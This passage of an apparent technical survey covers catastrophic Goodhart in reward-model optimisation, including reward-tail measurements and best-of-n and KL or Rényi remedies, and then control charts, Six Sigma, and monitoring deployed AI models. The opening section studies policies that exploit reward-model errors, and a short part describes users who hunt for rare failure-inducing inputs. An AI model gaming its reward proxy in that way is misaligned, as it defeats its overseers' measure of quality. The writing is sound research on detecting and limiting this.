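- If $X$ and $V$ are independent, $X$ is subexponential, and its tail is heavier than $V$'s by a factor that outgrows $t^p$ for some $p>1$, the average true value of the remaining outputs tends to the average over all outputs.
- If $X$ and $V$ are independent, $X$ has a tail that falls fast enough (as a normal tail does), and $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit.

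*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains the difference with the same contrast as between students' heights and their follower counts. When tails are heavy, nearly all of a very high total comes from one component, which here is the error.

### When errors depend on the true value

The reassuring results for light tails assume that errors are independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. For instance, ambitious plans probably vary more in quality and are also harder to evaluate. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected more broadly that a proxy often works in the ordinary situations that inspired it and fails elsewhere, so its errors do not behave like independent noise.

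Selection can be harmful even when every error is normal with mean zero, if the errors depend on the true value. In the example with good and bad outputs, suppose errors on bad outputs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. Then 62% of outputs that score above 1 are good, but only 6% of those that score above 4 are. Gui and colleagues prove that when errors are normal, selection eventually favours the true value with the most variable errors, even if that value is the lowest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a case in which the average true value falls without limit, although the errors have the same mean and variance at every true value. If errors are independent of the true value, choosing outputs above a threshold is at worst no better than choosing at random.

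Dependence may also explain the results of an influential 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which a fixed reward model replaced human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the true reward as rising with the square root of the divergence and then declining. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence because the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, though they acknowledge that the models in Gao's experiment may have had heavier tails.

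### Measured reward tails

Kwa and colleagues examined the distribution of rewards from two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. They then used probability plots to compare the sorted rewards with those expected from a normal or exponential distribution, and the Hill estimator to estimate the reciprocal of the tail index from the largest values.

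Pythia's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's rewards for Llama's texts, and the Hill estimates never settled on a value, whereas they should for a power law. Starling's rewards for random tokens were ambiguous. They had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, with one outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of the range, which would imply a tail index of 5, but it fluctuated over the rest of the range.

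An automated search for high-scoring sequences found a maximum reward of only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. A policy that wrote the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward, but its divergence from Llama would be 13.35 because Llama was very unlikely to write that sequence.

These measurements are of the reward $U$, not the error $X$. A light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely, since otherwise extreme errors would have to cancel extreme true values, but it doesn't show that errors are independent of the true value. A sample of 16,000 also provides little information about outputs rarer than 1 in 16,000. Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top-scoring fraction $\delta$ of outputs changes the average result of best-of-$n$ selection by at most $n\delta$ times the range of true values. A defect in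 the top millionth of outputs would therefore barely affect a test with 1,000 candidates, but it could determine the result of a search through ten million.

Gui and colleagues also tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, so they knew both $U$ and $V$. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all on a programming task, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. Choosing the program that Starling-7B scored highest out of 32 gave a correct one 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random, even though Kwa and colleagues had found mostly light-tailed rewards from a Starling model of that size. The correctness of top-scoring answers and the model's overall accuracy in ranking answers both predicted well where a limit on $n$ would improve results, but the spread of the highest scores did not help predict this.

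### Bounded rewards

A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If every reward lies between 0 and $R$, a policy with divergence $D$ from the base model can raise the average reward by at most $R\sqrt{D/2}$ (a consequence of Pinsker's inequality), so a tiny divergence allows only a small gain. The bound must apply to each reward, because Kwa and colleagues show that applying a bounded function to the average reward does not prevent the problem.

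Bounds can create new errors if the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

A bound does not prevent ordinary over-optimisation either. The scores in the three-answer example, for example, all lie between 0 and 1. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a model with five possible outputs and bounded errors, in which optimisation raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then lowers it to 0.40. Best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them into a fixed range without changing their order does not change which output is selected.

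### Limits on optimisation and other penalties

Another remedy is to limit how much more likely any output can become. Best-of-$n$ selection does this, since it makes no output more than $n$ times as likely as before. By the density-ratio bound for overlapping distributions, a failure rate of $e$ before selection is therefore at most $ne$ after it. With 100 samples, a failure rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 10,000. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends a similar cap for training.

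For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping a fraction of at least about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates, where $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true value. With $\rho=0.99$, that is the top 14%. This rule can be far too strict. It would forbid any selection with the t-distributed errors in the table, even though keeping only outputs above 2 (the top 7%) raises the share of good ones from 50% to 83%.

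Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose limits on $n$ and the other half to test them. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on the six bad combinations and by 0.85 points overall, compared with always using 32 candidates. A softer selection rule did about as well.

Other penalties are more sensitive to large changes in probability. One is the Rényi divergence of order 2, $\log\sum_x P(x)^2/Q(x)$. In the power-law example, it is about 18 for the change whose KL divergence is 0.0003. But scaling up the tail to probability $c/t$ adds only about $(c/t)^2/S(t)$ to the sum. If the tail index is below 2, so that the variance is infinite, this term tends to zero as $t$ grows and the penalty fails.

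In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that Rényi penalties limit the average reward when the reward's tails are no heavier than a stretched exponential's. They also trained a small language model on rewards with artificially heavy tails and scored its outputs with a stronger reward model. With a KL penalty, these scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they typically rose and levelled off. However, every penalty had the same coefficient, and Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence at these orders, so part of the benefit may come from a stricter penalty.

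*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts how cautiously it selects a response to each prompt, based on the prompt's highest scores. With up to 1,024 samples, this gave higher true rewards than a rule that was always cautious, and it avoided the declines seen with best-of-$n$. The paper calls scores "heavy-tailed" when they bunch near a fixed maximum, so its tests don't cover unbounded errors.

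A more direct remedy is to make the reward model accurate on the outputs that selection favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that when a reward model misranks only the best outputs, results can look acceptable at small divergences before performance collapses. It also finds that ranking those outputs correctly is enough to guide training.

### Users who look for failures

Adversarial users are also optimisers, but they search through inputs. A user who finds a very rare input on which a model always fails can submit it repeatedly, and others can copy it. No density-ratio bound helps, because the user can make the input as common as they like.

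Users can also retry the same input on a stochastic model, as the attackers in Schaeffer and colleagues' data did. Limiting retries reduces the chance that the model fails on one of them, but it doesn't protect against an input on which the model fails every time.

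## Where normality enters control charts and Six Sigma

Quality engineers use the standard deviation in control charts, which help them decide whether a process has changed, and in capability figures, such as Six Sigma's 3.4 defects per million, which estimate how often an unchanged process will produce a bad item. Both use thresholds a few standard deviations from the mean, but a wrong assumption about the tail does far more damage to capability figures than to control charts.

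### How a Shewhart chart works

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, distinguishes chance causes, the many influences that always make a product vary a little, from assignable causes, such as a faulty batch of material, which an engineer can find and remove. To look for assignable causes, the engineer:

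1. collects a baseline sample, usually in small groups of items made close together
2. draws a centre line at the baseline mean
3. estimates the standard deviation of the plotted quantity and draws control limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line
4. plots each new value, and treats any point outside the limits as an alarm.

In one of Shewhart's examples, inspectors checked about 483 telephone parts a month for a year and found 1.09% defective. If each part independently has that chance of being defective, the monthly share has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.0109\times0.9891/483}$, or 0.47 percentage points, and the upper limit, three standard deviations above the average, is about 2.5%. The shares for May (3.0%) and October (2.8%) exceeded that limit, and engineers later found at least some of the causes.

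### The average run length

Suppose the points are independent and each falls outside the limits with probability $p$. The first alarm then comes at point $k$ with probability $(1-p)^{k-1}p$, so the average run length is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,(1-p)^{k-1}p=\frac1p .$$

For a normal distribution, $p=0.0027$ and the average run length is 370.4. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance, $p=0.0132$ and the average run length is about 76. The process is in control in both cases, so every alarm is false. The chance of at least one false alarm in 100 points is 24% for the normal distribution and 74% for the t distribution.

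A light-tailed distribution can also cause frequent false alarms. Klebanov and Volchenkova's mixture of two normals is light-tailed, but 2.4% of its values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, which gives an average run length of about 41.

These figures assume that the engineer knows the true mean and standard deviation. In practice, the engineer estimates them from a finite baseline, so the average run length varies widely from chart to chart, even when the data are normal. *The performance of X̄ control charts for large non-normally distributed datasets* (Huberts, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2018) simulated charts with limits based on 30 averages of five normal values each, and adjusted the limits so that the run length, averaged over all such charts, would be about 370. Five percent of the charts had an average run length below 32, and another 5% had an average above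 1,224.

Real data often violate the other assumptions too. *The x-bar control chart under non-normality* (Schoonhoven and Does, 2010) cites a survey of 235 quality-control applications, most of which did not meet the assumptions of normality and independence.

### Extreme values in the baseline

Heavy tails can also make a chart miss real changes, because extreme values in the baseline widen the limits. Suppose 99 baseline values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the hundredth is 20. The standard deviation of all 100 is 2.24, and the upper limit rises from 3 to 6.9. If the process then shifts upwards by 3, half of all points would exceed the original limit, but only about one in 21,000 would exceed the new one.

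The outlier's effect depends on how the engineer estimates the standard deviation. A common method for charts of single values divides the average absolute difference between successive values by 1.128, the expected absolute difference between two independent draws from a standard normal. The value of 20 affects two of the 99 differences, so the estimate rises only to 1.34 and the upper limit to 4.2. After the shift, about 11% of points exceed that limit.

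Schoonhoven and Does measured this effect in simulations with a baseline of 20 samples of six values. Each plotted point was the average of six new values, and the limits allowed for the uncertainty of a normal baseline. They compared several estimates of the standard deviation. The pooled estimate is the square root of the 20 samples' average variance, while a simpler one is the average of their standard deviations.

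| | Normal data, pooled estimate | t data ($\nu=4$), pooled estimate | t data ($\nu=4$), average of standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm per point | 0.27% | 0.88% | 1.05% |
| Chance of an alarm per point after a shift of one standard deviation | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Average number of points until the shift raises an alarm | 4.7 | 11.8 | 4.4 |

With the pooled estimate, t-distributed data produced three times as many false alarms as normal data, and the shift took two and a half times as long to detect, even though the chance of an alarm at each point after the shift was slightly higher. This is possible because the detection time and the chance of an alarm are both averages over many charts. If nine charts detect a shift with probability 30% per point and a tenth does so with probability 1%, the average probability is 27%, but the average wait is 13 points, mostly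 because of the tenth chart. Similarly, in the simulations, a few baselines with extreme values produced charts that hardly ever raised an alarm. Averaging the standard deviations gives extreme values less weight and removes most of the delay, but causes a few more false alarms.

Instability in the baseline has a similar effect. Shewhart calculated a standard deviation of 465 megohms from 204 measurements of electrical insulation taken together, but only 328 from the variation within successive groups of four. The larger figure included process changes that the chart was supposed to detect, so he recommended small groups.

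### Why averaging helps less than expected

A natural remedy for non-normal data is to plot averages, since the central limit theorem makes averages of many independent values nearly normal. Shewhart considered averages of only four values close enough to normal. He drew 25 samples of four from each of three distributions (uniform, normal and triangular) and found no false alarms. But none of these distributions is heavy-tailed, and 25 perfectly normal averages would have only a 7% chance of producing any false alarms.

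Huberts and colleagues tested the remedy on heavier tails. They set limits that would give normal data an average run length of 1,000. When the process mean and standard deviation are known, those limits are about 3.29 standard deviations from the centre. With averages of 30 values, the t distribution with four degrees of freedom gave average run lengths between 312 and 401, depending on the size of the baseline. A log-normal distribution gave average run lengths between 121 and 128. The table shows their results for the largest baseline, 200 averages.

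| Values in each average | Normal | t, $\nu=10$ | t, $\nu=4$ | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,009 | 550 | 187 | 82 |
| 30 | 998 | 876 | 401 | 128 |
| 250 | 1,004 | 977 | 770 | 342 |
| 1,000 | 1,002 | 1,001 | 913 | 647 |

Averages of 100 values were enough for mildly non-normal data, but for the log-normal, false alarms were still about 50% too frequent with averages of 1,000. The errors were smaller with a lower target. With a target of 100 and averages of 30 values, the t distribution gave about 80.

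The reason is that the central limit theorem works from the centre outwards. An average of $n$ values has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. It can land $k$ of these standard deviations from the mean because many values are slightly high, which has roughly the normal probability. It can also do so because a single value is about $k\sqrt n$ standard deviations out. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the chance that a value is more than $x$ standard deviations from the mean is about $1.5/x^4$ when $x$ is large. With $n$ values that could be the extreme one, the total chance is about

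$$n\cdot\frac{1.5}{(k\sqrt n)^4}=\frac{1.5}{n\,k^4}.$$

The probability that a single extreme value pushes an average more than $k$ standard deviations from the mean falls only in proportion to $1/n$ as $n$ grows, while the normal probability falls with $k$ roughly like $e^{-k^2/2}$. The two are equal at about 3.6 standard deviations for averages of 30 values, 4.7 for averages of 1,000 and 6.1 for averages of a million. Beyond that distance, an extreme average is more likely to come from a single extreme value, and normal theory understates the risk. The discrepancy begins somewhat closer in, so run lengths are already too short at 3.29 standard deviations. Averaging therefore makes the probabilities near the centre approximately normal at much smaller $n$ than those in the tail.

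### A weighted average that is more robust

A different kind of averaging works better. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart plots

$$Z_i=\lambda X_i+(1-\lambda)Z_{i-1},$$

where $X_i$ is the newest value and $\lambda$ is its weight. Borror and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness of the EWMA control chart to non-normality*, showed that a chart of this kind can keep an average run length reasonably close to its normal value for both skewed and heavy-tailed data, while still detecting shifts in the mean well.

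*Robustness of the EWMA control chart for individual observations*, by Human, Kritzinger and Chakraborti, repeated the test with more distributions. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the average run length was 345 with $\lambda=0.05$, compared with 372 for normal data. It fell to 275 with $\lambda=0.1$ and 189 with $\lambda=0.2$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the limits are 2.49 standard deviations of $Z$ from the centre, where the distribution of an average is closer to normal than it is at 3. A single value also has little influence. If $Z$ starts at the centre, one new value must be about 8 standard deviations out to raise an alarm on its own.

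The chart did worse with occasional outliers. When 5% of values came from a normal distribution with five times the usual standard deviation, the average run length fell to 281 even with $\lambda=0.05$, and to 221 with ten times the usual standard deviation. Human and colleagues also warn that heavy smoothing delays detection. If $Z$ is near the lower limit, a value 15 standard deviations above the centre does not raise an immediate alarm. Such a chart suits gradual changes but would miss many individual severe errors.

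### Capability indices and 3.4 defects per million

Control limits describe how a process varies. Specification limits state what a customer will accept, and a process can stay within its control limits while producing many unacceptable items. Capability indices compare the two. For a process with mean $m$, standard deviation $\sigma$, and specification limits $L$ and $U$, the usual ones are

$$C_p=\frac{U-L}{6\sigma},\qquad C_{pk}=\frac{\min(U-m,\;m-L)}{3\sigma}.$$

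The capability index $C_p$ ignores where the process is centred, while $C_{pk}$ measures the distance from the process mean to the nearer specification limit. Both are ratios and assume nothing about the distribution. People assume normality when they convert an index into a defect rate, for example by reading $C_{pk}=1$ as 0.135% of items beyond the nearer limit.

A Six Sigma process has specification limits six standard deviations from its target, so $C_p=2$. If it is normal and perfectly centred, it produces 0.002 defects per million. Bill Smith, the Motorola engineer who originated the programme, and his colleagues assumed that a process mean could drift by as much as 1.5 standard deviations over time. A 2000 article in Quality Digest explains that a shift of this size raises the defect rate to the better-known figure of 3.4 per million. The nearer limit is then 4.5 standard deviations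 away, and $1-\Phi(4.5)=0.0000034$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

Critics object to the shift. GIGAcalculator criticizes many Six Sigma tables and calculators for applying it by default, so that a process measured at 4.5 standard deviations appears as "6σ". The rate of 3.4 defects per million also doesn't identify a particular process, because limits at five standard deviations with a shift of 0.5 give the same rate. The *Quality Digest* article credits P.R. Tadikamalla with pointing this out. A lasting shift of 1.5 standard deviations isn't inevitable either. It equals three standard deviations of an average of four items, so a chart of such averages would detect it in two points on average.

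The assumption of normality matters much more than the shift. The table gives defects per million for three distributions with the same standard deviation and specification limits at six standard deviations.

| Distribution | Centred | Shifted by 1.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.002 | 3.4 |
| Student t, $\nu=4$ | 1,060 | 1,790 |
| Klebanov and Volchenkova's mixture of two normals | 7,100 | 8,500 |

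The normal, t and light-tailed mixture processes all have the same capability indices. After the shift, the t distribution puts about 1,560 per million beyond the nearer limit, 460 times the figure for the normal distribution, and about 220 per million beyond the further one. The mixture puts even more beyond the limits, because its tail becomes lighter than the t distribution's only more than six standard deviations out.

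### The dispute over control limits

Quality specialists have argued for decades about whether control charts need normal data. Wheeler (2019), in *The Normality Myth*, calls this requirement the oldest myth about control charts, dates it to 1935 and says that Shewhart rejected it. Wheeler sees the control limits as an economic rule for deciding when to investigate. Wheeler and Neave (2015) describe two mistakes: treating ordinary variation as a sign of trouble, and treating trouble as ordinary variation. Nobody can avoid both completely, so the aim is to minimise their total cost.

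Shewhart's 1931 text largely supports this reading. He argued that an engineer seldom knows the distribution well enough to calculate exact probabilities, and that a good statistical pedigree does not justify a rule. The justification "must come from empirical evidence that it works". He chose three standard deviations because experience suggested that this was an acceptable economic value. As a mathematical backstop he cited Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

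$$P\big(|X-m|\ge k\sigma\big)\le\frac1{k^2}.$$

Values at least $k\sigma$ from the mean $m$ contribute at least $k^2\sigma^2\,P(|X-m|\ge k\sigma)$ to the variance $\sigma^2$, so $P(|X-m|\ge k\sigma)\le 1/k^2$. At most 1/9 of values, about 11%, can therefore lie three or more standard deviations from the mean. A variable that equals $-3$ or $3$ with probability 1/18 each, and 0 otherwise, reaches this bound. For distributions with a single strong peak, Schoonhoven and Does credit Shewhart with a bound of 5%.

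Chebyshev's inequality is general, but it gives weak protection. At three-sigma limits it allows a false-alarm rate of up to 11%, which would mean an average run length of only nine points. The bound uses the true standard deviation, which may differ greatly from a baseline estimate, and it does not apply if the variance is infinite, as the fitted curves implied for two of Pernot's nine chemical test sets.

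In practice, false alarms are usually much rarer than the bound allows. JMP's *Probability Limits on Control Charts* gives the share of values within three standard deviations as 99.7% for a normal distribution, 98.2% for a log-normal and 100% for a uniform one. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom has power-law tails and an infinite fourth moment, yet 98.6% of its values lie within three standard deviations. A few very large values raise the standard deviation, so most other values lie well inside the limits.

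Baudin (2024), in *Process Control and Gaussians*, replies that a control chart should be judged by its ratio of true alarms to false ones, not by the share of values inside the limits. This ratio depends on how often the process changes. Suppose the false-alarm rate is 1.3%, as for the t distribution, and the chart catches every real change. If real changes occur every 20 points, there are about four true alarms for each false one. If they occur every 1,000 points, there are about 13 false alarms for each true one, compared with three under normality. Baudin argues that modern factories often resemble the second case, and that workers soon stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false.

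Critics therefore want limits matched to the distribution. William Levinson, commenting on Flaig (2011), *The Sound of One Tail Flapping*, says that a skewed distribution can easily produce ten times the expected number of false alarms on one side. He recommends that engineers identify the distribution and set limits with a known false-alarm rate. A reader of Wheeler's article gives the example of pharmaceutical companies, which count microbes in their production rooms. These counts are naturally skewed, and regulation requires the companies to investigate every point outside the limits and document the investigation.

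The way an engineer estimates the standard deviation can make the problem worse. Another reader simulated 10,000 values from an exponential distribution and found an expected false-alarm rate of 1.8% when the limits were based on the overall standard deviation, 2.5% when they were based on the average difference between successive values, and 4.1% when they were based on the median difference. The factors that convert these differences into standard deviations, such as 1.128, assume a normal distribution, even if the choice of three standard deviations does not.

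Limits matched to a heavy-tailed distribution detect real shifts more slowly, however. For the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, limits at 4.68 standard deviations would restore the normal average run length of 370, but they would also raise the average number of points needed to detect a shift of three standard deviations from two to about 26. If a process changes often, or its changes are expensive, the extra false alarms from the ordinary limits may be worth accepting. Steve Prevette, replying to Levinson, suggests choosing whichever method has the lower total cost, including the cost of training people to use it.

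Fitting a distribution first is also circular. The fit is meaningful only if the process was stable while the baseline data were collected, and engineers use the chart to check that stability. If a process has drifted between two settings, a flexible curve may fit the combined data well and make the drift look like ordinary variation. An interview published by JMP similarly describes transforming data to look normal as often ill-advised, especially while the limits are being set. The circularity objection is strongest for new processes and weaker for those with a long record, such as the microbe counts, where the same skewed pattern recurs year after year.

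Shewhart's own position was more mixed than either side suggests. He denied that theory could justify the limits, but he also expected about three false alarms in 1,000 points when the baseline is large, which is the rate for a normal distribution. Baudin quotes a passage in which Shewhart chooses a coverage of 0.9973, also the normal figure, because engineers customarily used a similar figure. The limits can be a sensible rule of thumb even if that false-alarm rate is wrong, but anyone who quotes an average run length of 370 is also making a claim about the distribution.

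### Which uses need normality

The further out a threshold lies, the more a calculation depends on the assumed shape of the tail. The normal and t distributions compared earlier differ modestly at three standard deviations but enormously at six. Chebyshev's bound is 41 times the normal probability at three standard deviations and 14 million times the normal probability at six.

Normality therefore matters far less for detecting a change than for estimating a small defect probability. If a chart gives too many false alarms, its users can see the problem and widen the limits. But if a defect rate is estimated at 3.4 per million when it is really 1,560, the error can go unnoticed because few tests are large enough to reveal it. A commenter in Quality Digest similarly says that wrongly assuming normality might multiply a chart's false alarms by 10 or 20, but can make an estimated defect rate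 wrong by orders of magnitude.

The learned model of molecular energies described earlier shows how easily ordinary data can hide heavy tails. Its root mean squared error was 2.44 kcal/mol, so if its errors were normal around zero, 5% would exceed 4.8 kcal/mol in absolute value. The measured threshold was 4.7. Someone who checked only this would have concluded that a normal distribution fit the errors almost perfectly, although their kurtosis was 29 instead of the normal value of 3. A chart with limits at three standard deviations might still serve as a rough warning of change in such a model, particularly if its users set the limits by experience, and some charts don't assume normality. Estimating how often the errors exceed six standard deviations would require evidence about the tail.

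Even a perfectly designed control chart detects changes in a process, not the severity of individual errors. If a model's errors keep the same heavy-tailed distribution from month to month, the process is in control, and an alarm triggered by an enormous error counts as false even if the error is a severe failure. Searching for an assignable cause won't prevent the next such error.

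## Monitoring a learned model in use

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts for AI in hospitals. When a chart raises an alarm, the hospital looks for a cause and decides whether to correct the model or its own data collection. The method comes from factories, where its use assumes that the process is stable, its items are independent, each item has a measurable characteristic with a tolerance, inspection is prompt, and variation comes from many small causes. Each assumption holds for some uses of learned models and fails for others.

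### Testing the factory premises

A model with fixed parameters doesn't wear out as a machine does, but its inputs, and so its errors, can still change when new users arrive, existing users find new uses for it, or a hospital replaces a scanner. The supplier may also update the model. Stability is therefore most plausible for a fixed model with one task and a settled group of users, and least plausible for a general chatbot.

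Failures are often not independent, because similar inputs fail together. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs a week and fails on 1% of them. If failures are independent, the weekly count averages 10 and exceeds the usual upper control limit of 19 in about 0.3% of weeks. Now suppose the outputs come in 20 batches of 50 near-identical requests, and each batch fails or succeeds as a whole. The average is still 10, but 18% of weeks contain at least one failed batch, and so at least 50 failures. Faults shared by every copy of a model have the same effect on a larger scale. Observations taken in quick succession are often correlated too. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) describes a quick remedy, which is to keep only some of the observations, such as one in ten. That makes the chart ten times slower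 to react and doesn't always work.

A temperature forecast or a yes/no diagnosis has a measurable characteristic, but open-ended text may not. ChatEHR, a hospital system that Pfeffer and Shah (2026) describe, lets staff use language models with a patient's whole record and includes both kinds of task. Its automations combine a fixed prompt with fixed data to perform one task, so staff can define an error in advance. In its interactive mode, staff can ask free-form questions, and an answer can omit something, invent something or stress the wrong thing. Reviewers can grade these answers, but a chart of the grades also reflects changes in how the reviewers grade.

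Weather forecasts can be inspected promptly, but in medicine the correct answer may take months to emerge. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that when an AI system reports X-rays without a radiologist, hospitals also lose their usual audits of discrepancies between reports. The paper suggests that radiologists could re-read a random selection. This works for frequent errors but is too slow at finding rare ones. If a model reports 1,000 X-rays a day and fails severely on 1 in 10,000, re-reading 1% of them would uncover about one of the 100 or so severe failures expected every 1,000 days.

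Staff approval of a model's outputs is a doubtful substitute for inspecting them. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject the findings of commercial chest X-ray systems. At one trust, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to about 83% over ten sessions. The study had no verified diagnoses, so it could not show whether the readers had learned to trust the systems for good reason or had become less careful.

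The assumption that variation in a model's errors comes from many small causes fails when a few unusual inputs cause most of the variation. This matters more for control charts of individual errors than for charts of averages. Engineers can use charts that don't assume a normal distribution.

### Charts of p-values

*Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) plots p-values instead of measurements. A p-value here is a number $P_t$ between 0 and 1, calculated from the data up to time $t$, that satisfies $P(P_t\le a)\le a$ for every $a$ while the process is in control. The chart raises an alarm when $P_t\le a$ for a chosen threshold $a$.

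Let $R$ be the number of points until the first alarm. However the p-values depend on one another, the chance of an alarm within the first $m$ points is at most $ma$. So $P(R\ge m)\ge 1-(m-1)a$, and the average run length satisfies

$$\operatorname{E}[R]=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}P(R\ge m)\;\ge\;\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\,1-(m-1)a\big)\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(1+\frac1a\Big).$$

Nguyen and Wang prove a stronger guarantee under conditional validity, which requires the chance that the p-value $P_t$ is at most $a$ to be no more than $a$, whatever happened earlier. The run length $R$ then satisfies $P(R>m)\ge(1-a)^m$, and summing over $m$ gives an average run length of at least $1/a$. With $a=0.0027$, the false-alarm rate of a three-sigma chart on normal data, the average run length is at least 370 points under conditional validity and at least 186 under any dependence, whatever the shape of the error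 distribution.

An error's rank among baseline errors gives such a p-value. If $k$ of the $n$ baseline errors are at least as large as the new one, the p-value is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

When the baseline errors and the new one are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so the p-value is valid. Its smallest possible value is $1/(n+1)$, which occurs when $k=0$. Chang and Ghafariasl give 100 to 125 observations as the standard guideline for setting up a chart. With 125, the p-value can't fall below 0.0079, so a chart with $a=0.0027$ would never raise an alarm, however large the error. The chart needs at least 370 baseline errors to be able to raise one. Even with a larger baseline, every error above the baseline's maximum gets the same p-value, regardless of its severity.

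Most charts compare all new items with the same baseline. Nguyen and Wang point out that conditional validity can then fail, because an unusual baseline affects every later p-value. With 99 baseline errors and $a=0.01$, an alarm requires a new error larger than the whole baseline. The chance of this averages 1% across baselines, but it is above 3% for about one baseline in 20 and below 0.1% for about one in 11. If new errors are independent, the run length averaged over all baselines is still at least $1/a$, but very long runs with some baselines can keep that average high even when others give frequent false alarms.

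Nguyen and Wang use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for batches of data. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They simulated charts with a baseline of 50 standard normal values, batches of 40 to 60 values and $a=0.01$. Each average below comes from 100 simulations, and some of the averages are imprecise.

| Distribution of new values | Average number of batches until an alarm |
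|---|---|
| Unchanged | about 1,470 |
| Mean higher by one standard deviation | 1.1 |
| Mean higher by half a standard deviation | 36 |
| Variance doubled | 374 |
| Cauchy (a power law with tail index 1) | 59 |

The chart needed about 3,000 values to detect the Cauchy distribution, despite its very heavy tail. The normal and Cauchy cumulative distributions differ by at most about 0.13, whereas shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation produces a maximum difference of 0.38. A chart that is valid for heavy-tailed data can therefore be slow to detect that a tail has become heavier. Smoothing the p-values did not help. An ordinary weighted average of p-values is generally not a valid p-value, so the charts used Nguyen and Wang's corrected averages, and they took between 1,900 and 7,400 batches to detect the Cauchy.

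These guarantees all assume a stable baseline. Wu (2025), in *Phase I Distribution-Free Control Charts for Individual Observations Using Runs and Patterns*, checks this without the circular step of fitting a distribution first. Wu marks each baseline value as above or below a threshold. If the process was stable, every ordering of the marks is equally likely. Suppose 10 of 20 errors are above the threshold, all in a row. Only 11 of the 184,756 possible orderings have this pattern, so the process probably changed while the engineer was collecting the baseline.

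### Charts for drift and calibration

A chart of error sizes can miss concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers, if typical errors stay about as large as before. In *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, Wu and Apley (2026) use a more sensitive quantity, the score vector. This is the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, calculated for each new labelled example. Fitting makes these gradients average zero over the training data. If their average over new data stays away from zero, different parameters would now fit better.

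In Wu and Apley's simplest test, the data followed $y=16x+5$ plus normal noise until half of the new values began to follow $y=12x+3$ instead. For linear regression, the score vector consists of the error and the error times $x$, up to a constant factor. After the change, the error averages −1 and the error times $x$ averages −2. In a typical run, a weighted moving average of the scores crossed its limit at the 58th observation after the change.

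The control limit has to allow for uncertainty in the fitted model as well as variation in new data. Wu and Apley use a bootstrap, which draws new samples with replacement from the training data and refits the model to each. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the examples, which stand in for future data. With 2,000 training examples and a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% per point, the actual rate stayed close to the target. An older method, which fits the model to half the data and sets the limit from the other half, had a false-alarm rate above 6% and generally needs at least 10,000 held-back examples to meet such a low target. Wu and Apley also detected changes in the physics of a simulated oscillator, using a neural network that only approximated its motion.

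The method requires correct answers and a model with usable gradients, so it can't be used with random forests. In the linear test, it refitted the model 100 times, which would take too much compute for a large language model.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed a chart that needs only a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. It monitors calibration: events to which the model gives a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. The user first chooses a kind of miscalibration worth detecting, by setting $\delta$ and $\gamma$ in

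$$g(p)=\frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma}.$$

If the model is miscalibrated in this way, events with a stated probability $p$ really happen with probability $g(p)$. After each outcome $y_t$, the chart updates a running total,

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\log\frac{\text{probability of }y_t\text{ under }g(p_t)}{\text{probability of }y_t\text{ under }p_t}\right).$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$, the chart tests for overconfidence, and a stated 99% becomes 91%. If the event happens, the total falls by 0.09 (but never below zero). If it doesn't happen, the total rises by 2.2, so a few confident mistakes close together can trigger an alarm. The control limits come from outcomes simulated with the stated probabilities, without any assumption of normality.

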